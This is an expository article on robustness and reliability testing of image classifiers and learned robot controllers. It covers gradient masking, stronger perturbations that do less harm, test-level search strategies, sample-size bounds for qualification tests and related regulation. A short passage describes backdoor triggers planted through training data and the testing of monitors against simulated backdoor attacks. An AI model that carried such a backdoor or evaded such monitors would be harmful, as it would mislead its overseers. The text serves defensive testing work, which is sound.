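Researchers who attack image classifiers have often seen accuracy stay steady or even rise as the perturbation limit grows. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which harmful changes to the image exist but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared 25 networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of them, with limits in brightness levels out of 255. AutoAttack was the strongest attack in the comparison.

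| Network | No attack | One-step, limit 8 | One-step, limit 16 | Iterated, limit 8 | Iterated, limit 16 | Iterated, no limit | AutoAttack, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one-step attacks, limit 16 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 |
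| Trained on iterated attacks, limit 8 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0 | 27.5 |

The network in the top row is more accurate under the single-step attack than without an attack, and its accuracy rises further when the perturbation limit doubles. The iterated attack reduces its accuracy to zero. Gomes plotted the loss of such networks along the direction of the gradient and found that it rises steeply close to the image and then drops again. A single large step passes over the peak, while an attack that takes small steps can change direction along the way.

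Gomes used a checklist from earlier work to spot these networks. An attack should succeed more often as its perturbation limit grows, and with no limit it should always succeed, because it can turn every image into the same uniform grey. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that treats the network as a black box. Gomes added that switching from a one-step to an iterated attack should not make accuracy collapse.

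No single check catches every case. The network in the top row fails the check on growing limits but passes the check on unlimited attacks. Of the 25 networks, only Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, kept any accuracy (4%) under the unlimited attack. The network trained with gradient clipping passes both checks, yet AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to zero at a limit where the iterated attack left 11.5%. An accuracy curve that falls as expected therefore does not prove that the search found the worst case.

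For some tasks, the grey image also shows how much robustness is possible. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, worked with handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can make every digit uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Networks still appeared to learn at limits of 0.5 and above, so the attacks used in training were not producing the grey image. They also found that a network trained at a limit of 0.3 classified 91% of digits correctly at that limit but 15% at 0.4, which is a reason to test beyond the level used in training.

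These checks need adapting for controllers. Even unlimited false readings cannot always make a robot fail, because the policy can respond only with actions it is able to produce. A tester can find an upper limit on the damage by letting an adversary choose the actions directly. If that adversary topples the robot and unlimited false readings do not, either the policy never produces the actions that topple it or the search missed the readings that trigger them. Gradients are also least informative when a motor command is at its maximum, because small changes in the reading then do not change the command.

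In ul Abdeen and Jin's 2025 tests on simulated robots, a one-step attack did more damage overall than iterated attacks with the same perturbation limit. Wherever the one-step attack did more damage, the iterated attacks had not found the worst case.

### One pattern at two sizes

In the one-step attack, doubling the limit doubles the same pattern. The larger version did less harm, with accuracy rising from 77.0% to 88.5%. This rise correctly measures the effect of one pattern at two sizes, but it is wrong as an estimate of the worst case. The larger pattern may even have helped, because the network scored only 71.0% on clean images. The attack calculates its pattern from the correct label, so a network trained on such patterns may have learned to infer the label from them.

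A scaled test applies exactly one perturbation at each intensity, and the perturbation at intensity 2 does not contain the one at intensity 1. The logic of nested budgets therefore does not apply, and the outcome need not get worse as intensity increases.

### The block that survives a stronger pulse

A solid block standing on shaking ground is a clear physical example. Zhang and Makris, in *Rocking Response of Free-Standing Blocks Under Cycloidal Pulses*, published their analysis in 2001. In it, the ground accelerates one way and then the other in a single sine wave. They gave the block the proportions of a locomotive that the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 had overturned. For a wave lasting about 0.6 seconds, their calculation gives two separate ranges in which the block topples:

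| Peak ground acceleration | Outcome |
|---|---|
| up to 0.75 g | stays standing |
| 0.75 to 1.58 g | rocks one way, comes back, strikes its base and topples the other way |
| 1.58 to 1.79 g | stays standing |
| above 1.79 g | topples at once, in the direction it first tips |

The reversed half of the wave explains the gap between the two toppling ranges. In the lower range, it pushes the block as the block rocks back, toppling it over the other side. A stronger wave tips the block so far that the reversed half has much less effect, and the block settles upright. An even stronger wave tips the block too far to rock back, so it topples.

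The result depends on what counts as failure. At 1.58 g the block already tilts past its balance angle, beyond which it would fall if the ground were still, but the ground motion brings it back. A tester who counted any tilt beyond that angle as a failure would see no safe gap. Likewise, if a robot's test run ends when it tilts to 45°, the tester can't see whether it would recover from 50°.

Zhang and Makris also found that the edges of these ranges can depend on small details of the model. For a faster wave, at 2.5 cycles per second, the lowest toppling acceleration was 3.24 g under a common simplification of the equations but 2.22 g under the full equations. They warned against using which objects fell and which stood to estimate the strength of past earthquakes. For similar reasons, the fact that a robot stayed up in an accident does not show that the push was weaker than the robot's critical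 intensity.

### Structural resurrection

Scaled earthquake recordings can produce the same reversal, which Vamvatsikos and Cornell (2002), in *Incremental Dynamic Analysis*, called structural resurrection. According to Lachanas and Vamvatsikos (2021), in *Rocking incremental dynamic analysis*, slight changes in the size or timing of a recording's many pulses can strengthen or weaken the response, but resurrection is rare in ordinary buildings because parts that yield absorb energy and dampen these differences. It usually occurs just below the shaking level at which the building collapses for good, so engineers ignore results above the level of the first collapse.

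Lachanas and Vamvatsikos found that rocking blocks usually show repeated resurrections, in which a block that topples at one shaking intensity survives a stronger one. They modelled a block 12 metres high and 1.33 metres wide, similar to an ancient column, and typically raised the peak ground acceleration in steps of 0.01 g. Under some earthquake recordings, the block alternated between toppling and surviving across narrow ranges of acceleration. Under others, it survived in a few ranges, separated by wide ones in which it toppled.

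They let the analyst decide whether to count the safe levels above the first failure, depending on what damages the object. If only overturning can harm it, as with a solid block, they recommend testing up to the strongest shaking that could occur at the site. For museum pieces or computer servers, which milder shaking already damages, they consider stopping at the first overturning enough. They also warn that violent rocking that an idealised column survives might crush the edges of a real one.

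In *Importance of Non-Simulated Failure Modes in Incremental Dynamic Analysis*, Alfarah, López-Almansa and Oller (2017) suspect that resurrection in buildings "might be merely due to the use of too simple models". They studied a seven-storey hotel in California where earlier work had reported one. A simple model of one of the hotel's frames collapsed at 0.68 g. A fuller model, whose columns could also fail in shear and stop carrying weight, collapsed at 0.49 g and gave a smoother curve.

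The comparison shows that the simple model overestimates the building's strength, but it is weak evidence about resurrection. It used only one recording, and neither model reproduced the reported resurrection, so the comparison could not show whether the fuller model removes the effect. The suspicion is still reasonable, and it also applies to robots. A simulated robot's gears stay intact in every collision, so the robot may survive a strong shove that would disable the real machine.

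### A leaning pole with a backup mode

A stronger push can also do less harm to the leaning pole from the earlier sections. The pole's lean grows by 20% a step, its motor can correct by at most 1, and the run fails when the lean exceeds 5. In this version, the motor also has a backup mode that doubles its limit to 2 but may increase wear. If the first push exceeds 1.2, the controller uses the backup mode for the whole run. Otherwise, it stays in normal mode throughout.

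The controller can withstand a push of size $w$ at every step indefinitely if $1.2w \le 1$ in normal mode, as before, or $1.2w \le 2$ in backup mode.

| Push at every step | Mode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.833 | normal | never fails |
| 1.0 | normal | fails on the 10th push |
| 1.2 | normal | fails on the 7th push |
| above 1.2, up to 1.667 | backup | never fails |
| 1.75 | backup | fails on the 13th push |
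| 2.0 | backup | fails on the 7th push |

Suppose a tester starts with pushes of strength 2.0 and lowers the strength in steps of 0.25. The controller fails at 2.0 and 1.75 but survives at 1.5. The tester stops there and reports that the controller withstands sustained pushes of 1.5, even though it would fail at 1.0.

An adversary with a budget of 1.5 can start with a push of 1.2, which leaves the controller in normal mode, and then push with 1.5 at every step. The run fails on the fifth push. For this controller, the worst case within a budget is monotone in the budget, with a threshold of 0.833, although the outcome of a constant push is not monotone in the size of the push. Shi and colleagues lowered the limit on the force applied to their four-legged robot step by step. Their method was sounder than that of the tester of the pole because their adversary could use less force than the limit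 allowed, but it still depended on the adversary finding the weaker attack.

The fatal band exists because the controller never changes the mode it has selected. If it switched to backup mode whenever the lean exceeded 1.2, the third push of size 1 would raise the lean to 1.44, and backup mode would then cancel it.

### What could cause reversals in learned controllers

Mode switching is the easiest cause to recognise. A robot may hand control to a recovery policy once it tilts far enough, so a moderate push that doesn't tilt it that far may do more harm than a stronger one. Panda and Guo's drone switches among five policies and could show this effect, but they did not look for it.

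Timing could matter for a walking robot much as it does for the block. A harder shove may make the robot put its foot down sooner, so that it is better braced for the next one. Even with a single push, a stronger one can do less harm if the timing varies. Weng and colleagues left the phase of the step to chance in their impact tests on the humanoid robot Digit, so a hard impact could do less harm than a mild one that landed at a worse moment.

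Training at one intensity could leave a controller unprepared for milder disturbances. The classifier that did best at the attack size it was trained on had this weakness, but it seems to be an extreme case. Shaeiri and colleagues compared a network trained for a limit of 8 brightness levels with one they retrained for 32. The table gives percentage accuracy under iterated attacks.

| Attack limit | Trained for 8 | Retrained for 32 |
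|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | 33 |
| 8 | 53 | 28 |
| 16 | 18 | 24 |
| 32 | 1 | 16 |

Retraining for strong attacks made the accuracy curve start lower and fall less steeply, but accuracy still fell at every step. The simulated lunar lander that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained against an adversary showed a similar tradeoff. In such cases, a stronger perturbation changes which of two controllers performs better, but it doesn't harm either one less.

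If the dynamics were chaotic, the outcome would depend on differences too small to control, and survival and failure would alternate from one perturbation level to the next, as they do for some rocking blocks. Chance variation in a small number of trials can produce the same pattern. Suppose a robot's true failure rate is 10% at one level and 20% at the next. With 20 runs at each level, the tester has about a 13% chance of counting fewer failures at the higher level. With 200 runs at each, the chance is well under 1%. Two of Liu's push experiments varied in this way, giving different success rates for the same unmodified humanoid at 150 N.

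A tester can tell whether chaos or noise caused a reversal by repeating runs in a simulator. With a fixed random seed, a chaotic system gives the same pattern of bands every time. A reversal caused by noise shrinks or disappears as the tester adds runs with new seeds.

Little direct evidence shows that learned controllers can fail within a range of perturbation intensities yet survive stronger perturbations. The pole example is invented, the block and building examples have no learned controller, and the clearest measured case of a stronger perturbation doing less harm comes from an image classifier.

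### Bad runs behind a good average

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, come closer, although they varied the simulator rather than the strength of a push. They trained deep networks to swing a pendulum and a pole on a cart upright, then derived from them small networks and short formulas that do the same job. Engineers like formulas because people can read and check them.

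A simulator approximates motion in time steps, and shorter steps normally mean smaller errors. Cyranka and colleagues changed the step length and switched between two standard methods of calculating the motion within each step. They also tested a published formula for controlling the pendulum. In the usual simulator, with steps of 0.05 seconds, the formula had an average return of −150, where 0 is the best possible, and the deep network had −149. With the other method, the formula's return dropped to −703, while the network's was −138.

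The formula can also fail when the simulation becomes more accurate. In the usual simulator, all 100 plotted runs settled upright. Cyranka and colleagues proved that with the same calculation and steps of 0.01 seconds or less, some runs repeat the same motion forever instead of settling. If we treat the simulator's error as the perturbation, this controller did well at the large error it was designed for but can fail at a smaller one. However, the step length also sets how often the controller acts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator's error.

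For the deep network on the cart, halving the step length hardly changed the average reward per step, but it made the worst run the researchers could find much worse. Over 2,000 steps, on a measure that also penalises speed, the worst score fell from 226.5 to −1,181.7 with the calculation used in training, and from 306.6 to about −396,000 with the other calculation. The search may have missed equally bad runs at the original step length.

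The search used an evolutionary algorithm to look for starting states that lead to a low return. In one simple case, a short formula for the pendulum scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, exactly the return for hanging straight down throughout. Both formulas the researchers derived for this task give a command of zero in that position, so a pendulum that starts there at rest never moves. An average over 100 random starting states will hardly ever include this one, but an adversary who can choose the starting state will use it.

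To prove that an endless orbit is real and not a rounding error, Cyranka and colleagues wrote it as a system of equations $G(x) = 0$. Here $x$ lists all the states of the orbit, and $G$ measures the gap between each state and the one that the simulator would produce from its predecessor, with the last state leading back to the first. For an approximate orbit $\bar x$ and a matrix $A$ that approximately inverts the derivative $DG$, they calculated three bounds:

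$$\|A\,G(\bar x)\| \le Y, \qquad \|I - A\,DG(\bar x)\| \le Z_0, \qquad \sup_{\|\delta\| \le r^*} \|A\,(DG(\bar x + \delta) - DG(\bar x))\| \le Z_2$$

If $Z_0 + Z_2 < 1$ and $Y/(1 - Z_0 - Z_2) \le r^*$, exactly one true orbit lies within $r^*$ of the approximate one. This is because the correction $x - A\,G(x)$ then moves any two nearby candidates closer together, so repeated corrections converge to a single orbit. For example, with $Y = 10^{-9}$ and $Z_0 + Z_2 = 0.5$, the true orbit is within about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of the approximate one. The computer works with intervals that are certain to contain the true numbers, so rounding can't invalidate the result.

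Cyranka and colleagues proved that very poor runs exist for the formulas and the small networks. For the deep network on the cart, they proved only that mild orbits exist, in which the system never quite settles and scores less than 0.914 a step instead of the ideal 1. They found its worst runs numerically but could not prove them, because the intervals grew too wide over 2,000 steps through a large network. The deep network was also the most robust of the three types in most comparisons. The paper shows that a controller with a good average score can still have very bad runs, but it does not show that a learned controller can survive a hard push and fail after a softer one.

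### Choosing which levels to test

Bisection is the cheapest way to locate a critical intensity. The tester starts with a safe level and a fatal one, tests the midpoint, and keeps whichever half still has one safe end and one fatal end. Eight runs narrow a range of 2 to less than 0.01. For the true worst case within a budget this is sound. For a scaled pattern, bisection finds some level where the outcome changes, which need not be the lowest. On the pole with a backup mode, the answer depends on where the search begins:

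| Search | Levels tested | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| Step down from 2.0 by 0.25 | 2.0, 1.75, 1.5 | a limit between 1.5 and 1.75 |
| Bisection between 0 and 3 | 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 1.6875, … | a limit of 1.667 |
| Bisection between 0 and 2 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, … | a limit of 0.833 |
| Step up from 0.25 by 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | a limit between 0.75 and 1.0 |
| Grid from 0.25 to 2.0 | all eight levels | failures at 1.0, 1.75 and 2.0 |

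Stepping up is the safer of the two stepping methods because it reaches the lowest fatal band first, provided the steps are no wider than the band. On the pole, that band is 0.367 wide, and steps of 0.625 would skip it by going from 0.625 to 1.25.

Stopping at the first failure can also give the wrong failure rate. If the sustained push in use is equally likely to have any size between 0 and 2, the controller fails in 35% of runs. A tester who finds the limit of 0.833 and assumes that every larger push is fatal would predict 58%, while one who finds only the limit of 1.667 would predict 17%. The overestimate may lead a company to reject a usable controller, but the underestimate is worse because it puts a dangerous one into service.

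A grid avoids both errors if it is fine enough. It is also the only one of these searches that can reveal a reversal, because the others stop testing or discard part of the range as soon as the outcome changes. The tester can save runs by following a coarse grid with bisection. On the pole, a grid of eight levels shows three changes of outcome, and five halvings locate each to within 0.01. This takes 23 runs, compared with 200 for a uniform grid of the same precision. The saving matters more if outcomes vary at random, because each level then needs many runs.

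On a physical robot, the order of the levels also matters. If testing goes from weak to strong, the joints are most worn and the motors hottest during the strongest pushes, so the effects of wear and heat can be mistaken for effects of intensity. Testing the levels in random order helps separate these effects, although a tester may prefer to leave the levels most likely to break something until last.

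Testing at a grid of strengths cannot rule out a different outcome in a band narrower than the grid spacing. For the rocking block, steps of 0.5 g would show toppling at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 g and miss the safe range between 1.58 and 1.79 g. Similarly, a controller can survive two neighbouring test levels and fail at a strength between them. Where a scaled test matters for safety, the tester should therefore also run an adversary that can use any strength up to the highest level tested. A failure under a weaker attack would show that a gap between tested levels is unsafe, but the strength of the evidence from finding no failure depends on how thorough the search was.

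## What a passed qualification test supports

A design that meets the criteria the tester fixed before a qualification test is accepted for a stated use. Suppose a company builds a delivery robot for offices, where people sometimes bump into it. It tests the robot in 299 runs, each with one push of up to 100 N from a random direction. The robot never falls, and the company calls its controller qualified for office use. That claim holds only if falling is the failure that matters, the pushes resemble real bumps, 299 runs are enough, and customers receive the same robot and weights the company tested.

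Pan and colleagues base any reliability claim on a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use (the operational envelope) and evidence. The evidence counts only while those conditions stay materially the same.

### Defining the failure and the use

If the company decides what counts as a failure after seeing the results, it can explain away almost any bad run. It might say that a robot that staggered into a desk did not really fall. Pan and colleagues also want the definition of failure to cover unacceptable conduct, such as unauthorised actions, even when the task succeeds.

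Failures also differ in severity, so Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If a robot falls on carpet in 1% of runs and each fall causes 100 euros of damage, the average cost is 1 euro per run. If another falls down the stairs in 0.1% of runs and each fall causes 50,000 euros of damage, the average cost is 50 euros per run. A pass mark based only on the number of falls would favour the second robot.

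The period of operation also matters. Hong and colleagues quote a definition of software reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. They recommend measuring time by use, such as miles driven or calls to an algorithm. Pushes are a natural unit for the office robot. If it falls after 1% of pushes and is pushed once a day, it will fall about once every 100 days. In a crowded station where it is pushed every ten seconds, it has a 97% chance of falling within the first hour. This figure assumes that the robot recovers fully between pushes, so the real chance may be higher.

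### How many failure-free runs are enough

Let $R$ be the probability that a controller survives one run. If runs are independent, it survives $n$ of them with probability $R^n$. The tester chooses $n$ so that a controller with reliability $R$ would pass with a probability of only $1 - C$, where $C$ is the confidence level:

$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln R}$$

At 95% confidence, supporting a reliability of 99% requires 299 runs without a failure, and 99.9% requires 2,995. Reducing the permitted failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs. At 99% confidence, supporting 99% reliability takes 459 runs instead of 299.

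The same equation gives the highest failure rate compatible with a test that had no failures. At 95% confidence, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so it is 0.3% after 1,000 runs.

The runs have to be independent samples of the stated use, so 1,000 runs in one building are not equivalent to one run in each of 1,000 buildings. The bound also applies to the tested mixture of conditions as a whole. If the tester divides 1,000 runs equally between four kinds of push, each kind gets only 250 runs and its bound is 1.2%.

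A test that allows no failures also rejects many good controllers. A longer test that allows one or two failures can reject fewer of them. All three plans in the table support 99% reliability at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if 1% of runs fail | If 0.5% fail | If 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

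With no failures allowed, a controller that fails half as often as the limit permits has a 78% chance of being rejected. The tester has to choose the plan before the test, because extending a 299-run test to 473 runs after seeing one failure gives a bad controller a second chance to pass.

### A clean random test and an adversary that always wins

Shi and colleagues' four-legged robot survived 1,000 trials with conventional pushes, yet a trained adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Let $q(w)$ be the probability that the random test produces the push sequence $w$, and let $F$ be the set of sequences that topple the robot. The random test estimates

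$$p_{\text{random}} = \sum_{w \in F} q(w)$$

and 1,000 clean runs show that this sum is probably below 0.3%. The adversary doesn't draw from $q$. It needs only one sequence in $F$, which it can use in every run.

Suppose one random sequence in a million topples the robot. A thousand random runs have a 0.1% chance of including such a sequence, and even a million runs would miss it 37% of the time. An adversary that has learned the sequence topples the robot every time. Longer random tests give a more precise estimate of $p_{\text{random}}$, but they cannot show that $F$ is empty.

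Which result matters depends on the robot's intended use. The 0.3% bound is relevant if the robot will meet only accidental bumps that resemble the random pushes, but it does not cover deliberate attempts to topple the robot.

The sample-size formula also applies to an adversary's attacks. If a controller survives 299 attacks by one trained adversary, that adversary probably succeeds less than 1% of the time. Another training run could still produce an adversary that always succeeds. To estimate how likely that is, a tester has to count adversaries instead of attacks. If ten independently trained adversaries all fail to topple the robot, up to 26% of further training runs could still produce a successful one, at 95% confidence. That bound covers only adversaries trained with the same method and budget.

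### Discovery tests and acceptance tests

A discovery test is used to find ways a design can fail, while an acceptance test checks whether the design meets a requirement. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) draws this distinction for US defence systems. It classes highly accelerated life testing (HALT) as a way to discover weaknesses during design, and treats reliability demonstration and acceptance tests separately.

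Manufacturers have sometimes wanted to use HALT for both purposes. Connolly and Rose (2003) describe an electronic fuze for a US Army weapon that might be stored for a long time before its only use. During a review of the fuze's qualification plan, someone implied that it could skip two standard climate tests, one for temperature and humidity and one for extreme temperatures, because it had already gone through HALT. Connolly and Rose questioned whether this was valid and looked for quantitative evidence.

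A short test at extreme stress may not reproduce what years of damp storage do to a plastic-encased chip, and a HALT programme that varies only temperature and vibration does not test the effects of humidity. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, distinguishes the widely accepted use of HALT to find root causes from proposals to use it to "demonstrate" reliability.

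Training an adversary against a learned controller is also a discovery test. The tester can change the attack as often as necessary, and a fall counts as success, so the share of attacks that succeed is not a failure rate for the field. An unsuccessful search is not automatically a pass either, because a tester who wants a good result can stop early. The buyer would have to fix the budget, the number of adversaries and the computing time beforehand to turn the search into an acceptance test. A pass would then mean that a search of that size had found no successful attack.

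The developer also shouldn't test the controller with the adversary used in training, because the controller may have learned to resist only the perturbations that adversary tends to produce. Shi and colleagues avoided this by training new adversaries against each retrained controller.

Threats found by red teams, the groups that imitate attackers, can still supply the cases for an acceptance test. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force recommends that the official testers work closely with red teams. The testers can then check systems against the threats the red teams have found, as far as those threats are detectable.

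Backdoors require another approach. An attacker plants one by altering the training data so that a particular signal, the trigger, later makes the system misbehave. The committee considers it intractable to test every possible trigger. For attacks meant to degrade performance, the committee recommends monitoring the AI component during use. Testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the component fail and check whether the monitor detects the failure. The sample-size formula suits this test well. If the monitor detects all 299 of 299 simulated attacks, it probably detects at least 99% of attacks of that kind. An attack that looks different to the monitor would need its own test.

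Some companies use adversarial tests to set operating limits. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by Advai, which sells such tests, describes attacking a model to find the points beyond which it is likely to fail. Advai claims that this establishes the "precise conditions" under which a system becomes unreliable, but it also admits that adversarial testing isn't exhaustive and needs continuous re-evaluation, which undercuts the word "precise". A company that sets its operating limit just below the known failures is assuming that the search was complete.

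### What a change does to earlier results

Pan and colleagues want developers to document any change to a system's model, tools or workflow and to retest the affected parts. After retraining, that can mean retesting the whole controller, since any of its weights may have changed.

A developer might hope to avoid a full retest by showing that the retrained controller behaves like the old one. For any fixed set of conditions,

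$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{outcomes differ})$$

Suppose the old controller passed 2,995 runs, which bounds its failure rate at 0.1%. The developer then runs both controllers through the same 299 simulated tests, and their outcomes never differ. This bounds the rate of different outcomes at 1%, so adding the two bounds limits the new controller's failure rate to 1.1%. But the new controller's 299 clean runs already bound its failure rate at 1%. A short comparison therefore cannot extend the old controller's 0.1% bound to the new one. The old failures remain useful as test cases, since a repaired weakness can return.

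A passed test is weaker evidence if the developer kept retraining and retesting the controller until it passed. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test by luck. If a developer retrains it ten times without improving it and tests each version, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will pass. A buyer who sees only the successful test will overestimate the strength of the evidence. The developer should report every attempt, or set a stricter pass mark that allows for the number of attempts.

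New sensors can invalidate test results even if the controller's weights stay the same. The National Academies committee warns that an update to a sensor's software can shift the data that reach an AI system, and that dirt on a sensor can do so gradually. Comparing recordings from the old and new sensors is a sensible first check, but only new runs with the robot show how the altered readings affect its behavior in a closed loop. Gradual changes are harder to deal with because nobody makes a decision that would prompt a retest. The committee calls detecting such shifts a major challenge, so an operator also needs scheduled checks.

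A new adversary can disprove a claim that no attack succeeds within a given budget, so the tester has to repeat the adversarial part of the qualification. The tester can keep the random results, because a new adversary doesn't change the controller or its failure rate under random pushes. The committee expects attacks on AI systems to evolve rapidly, as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s. A claim of resistance to attack therefore goes out of date faster than a claim about accidental bumps, and it should include the date and a description of the attacks tried.

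If the tester recorded a separate failure rate for each condition, and the disturbances at a new site are similar to those in the test, the controller needs new runs only for conditions that the test left out.

The operator should also retest if the controller fails more often in use than the qualification allows. Suppose a test bounded the failure rate at 0.3% per trip, and a robot then falls eight times in its first 1,000 trips. At a true rate of 0.3%, the robot would fall three times on average, and the chance of eight or more falls would be only about 1%. Either the controller has changed or the test didn't represent how the robot is used. This calculation assumes that the falls are independent and that the operator knows how many trips the robot made, but real failure records often violate one or both assumptions.

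### The record of 479 disengagements

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads have to report every time a car leaves autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. Pan and colleagues used the 479 disengagements in two years of these records to find out whether each company's cars were improving.

Counting events would give a misleading answer. Waymo reported the most disengagements, 224, but its cars also drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox reported 58 in fewer than 100,000 miles. Pan and colleagues therefore modelled the number of events $N_{mt}$ for company $m$ in month $t$ in proportion to the miles driven, $x_{mt}$:

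$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\left(x_{mt}\, e^{\alpha_m + \beta_m t}\right)$$

The miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which an event could have happened. The trend is $\beta_m$, and a value of −0.05 means the rate per mile falls by about 5% a month.

A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. Pan and colleagues measured any excess variation, or overdispersion, as

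$$\phi = \frac{1}{d}\sum \frac{(y - \hat\mu)^2}{\hat\mu}$$

where $y$ is an observed count, $\hat\mu$ the count that the model predicts, and $d$ the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters. A value near 1 agrees with the Poisson assumption. A value of 2 means that the variance is twice as large, so the standard error of the trend has to grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The table shows the corrected trends, with 95% intervals calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

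| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Overdispersion $\phi$ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

The correction moves Waymo's trend from about 1.9 standard errors below zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement, to 1.3, which Pan and colleagues do not distinguish from zero. They recommend continuing to monitor the trend instead of reporting progress. The trends for Cruise and Pony AI still hold after the correction.

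The data are too noisy to confirm or rule out a decline of 2.1% a month for Waymo, which would reduce its disengagement rate by about 40% in two years. The result is therefore not evidence that its cars failed to improve. Waymo also had the lowest rate of the four over the whole period, and a company that starts with few disengagements has less room for a large decline in their number.

The analysis has other limits, most of which Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They combined data from all of a company's cars, so a change in the fleet or its routes could look like a change in reliability. Their correction widens the error margins without explaining the extra scatter. Safety drivers often decide when to take over, and dangerous manoeuvres that nobody interrupts are not recorded. The data also don't include a failure rate predicted from laboratory tests, so they cannot show whether such a prediction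 was right.

Overdispersion also affects the decision to retest. If the delivery robot's falls cluster as strongly as Waymo's disengagements, eight falls when three were expected is about 2 standard deviations too many rather than 2.9. The operator would still have reason to investigate, but a weaker case for withdrawing the robot. Neither calculation is possible without exposure data. Pan and colleagues note that collections of reported AI incidents usually lack such data, so they are useful for classifying causes but not for estimating rates.

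### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include certain listed uses and some AI in regulated products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, its makers must also address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

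Article 15 therefore names kinds of perturbation but sets no size, schedule or pass mark. It leaves measurement methods to later work, which the Commission must encourage. In *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, whether a company has completed robustness test reports is a yes-or-no question, but whether the tests were thorough and covered all relevant scenarios requires a judgement in context.

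An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the article's new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also requires the Commission to request technical standards without undue delay, and those could contain specific tests. Products that meet certain conditions under a separate EU cybersecurity regulation will be presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its accuracy or robustness requirements.

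Robots may come under different rules. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing, the amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead write them into the EU's machinery regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which the new machinery rules should apply. Until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). For aircraft, the AI Act already required the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules. The commentary describes the latest aviation change as a technical correction.

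In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and invited comments until 6 October. The draft describes a four-stage method. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, an organisation states its objectives, designs an evaluation for its own context, takes the measurements and then questions the resulting evidence. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". The organisation has to choose the perturbations, their schedule and the pass mark. Two companies could therefore both follow the method and test similar robots so differently that nobody could compare the results.

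US policy on autonomous weapons is more explicit about adversaries. A Defense Department directive of January 2023, quoted by the National Academies committee, assigns the department's operational test director to evaluate such weapons in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The evaluation must provide "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failures have been minimised. The passage doesn't quantify sufficient confidence, so someone has to choose a confidence level before using the sample-size formula to calculate the number of runs.

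ASTM's draft pendulum test for legged robots is much more concrete. Until the draft becomes an active standard, a manufacturer can publish its test results but can't claim compliance.
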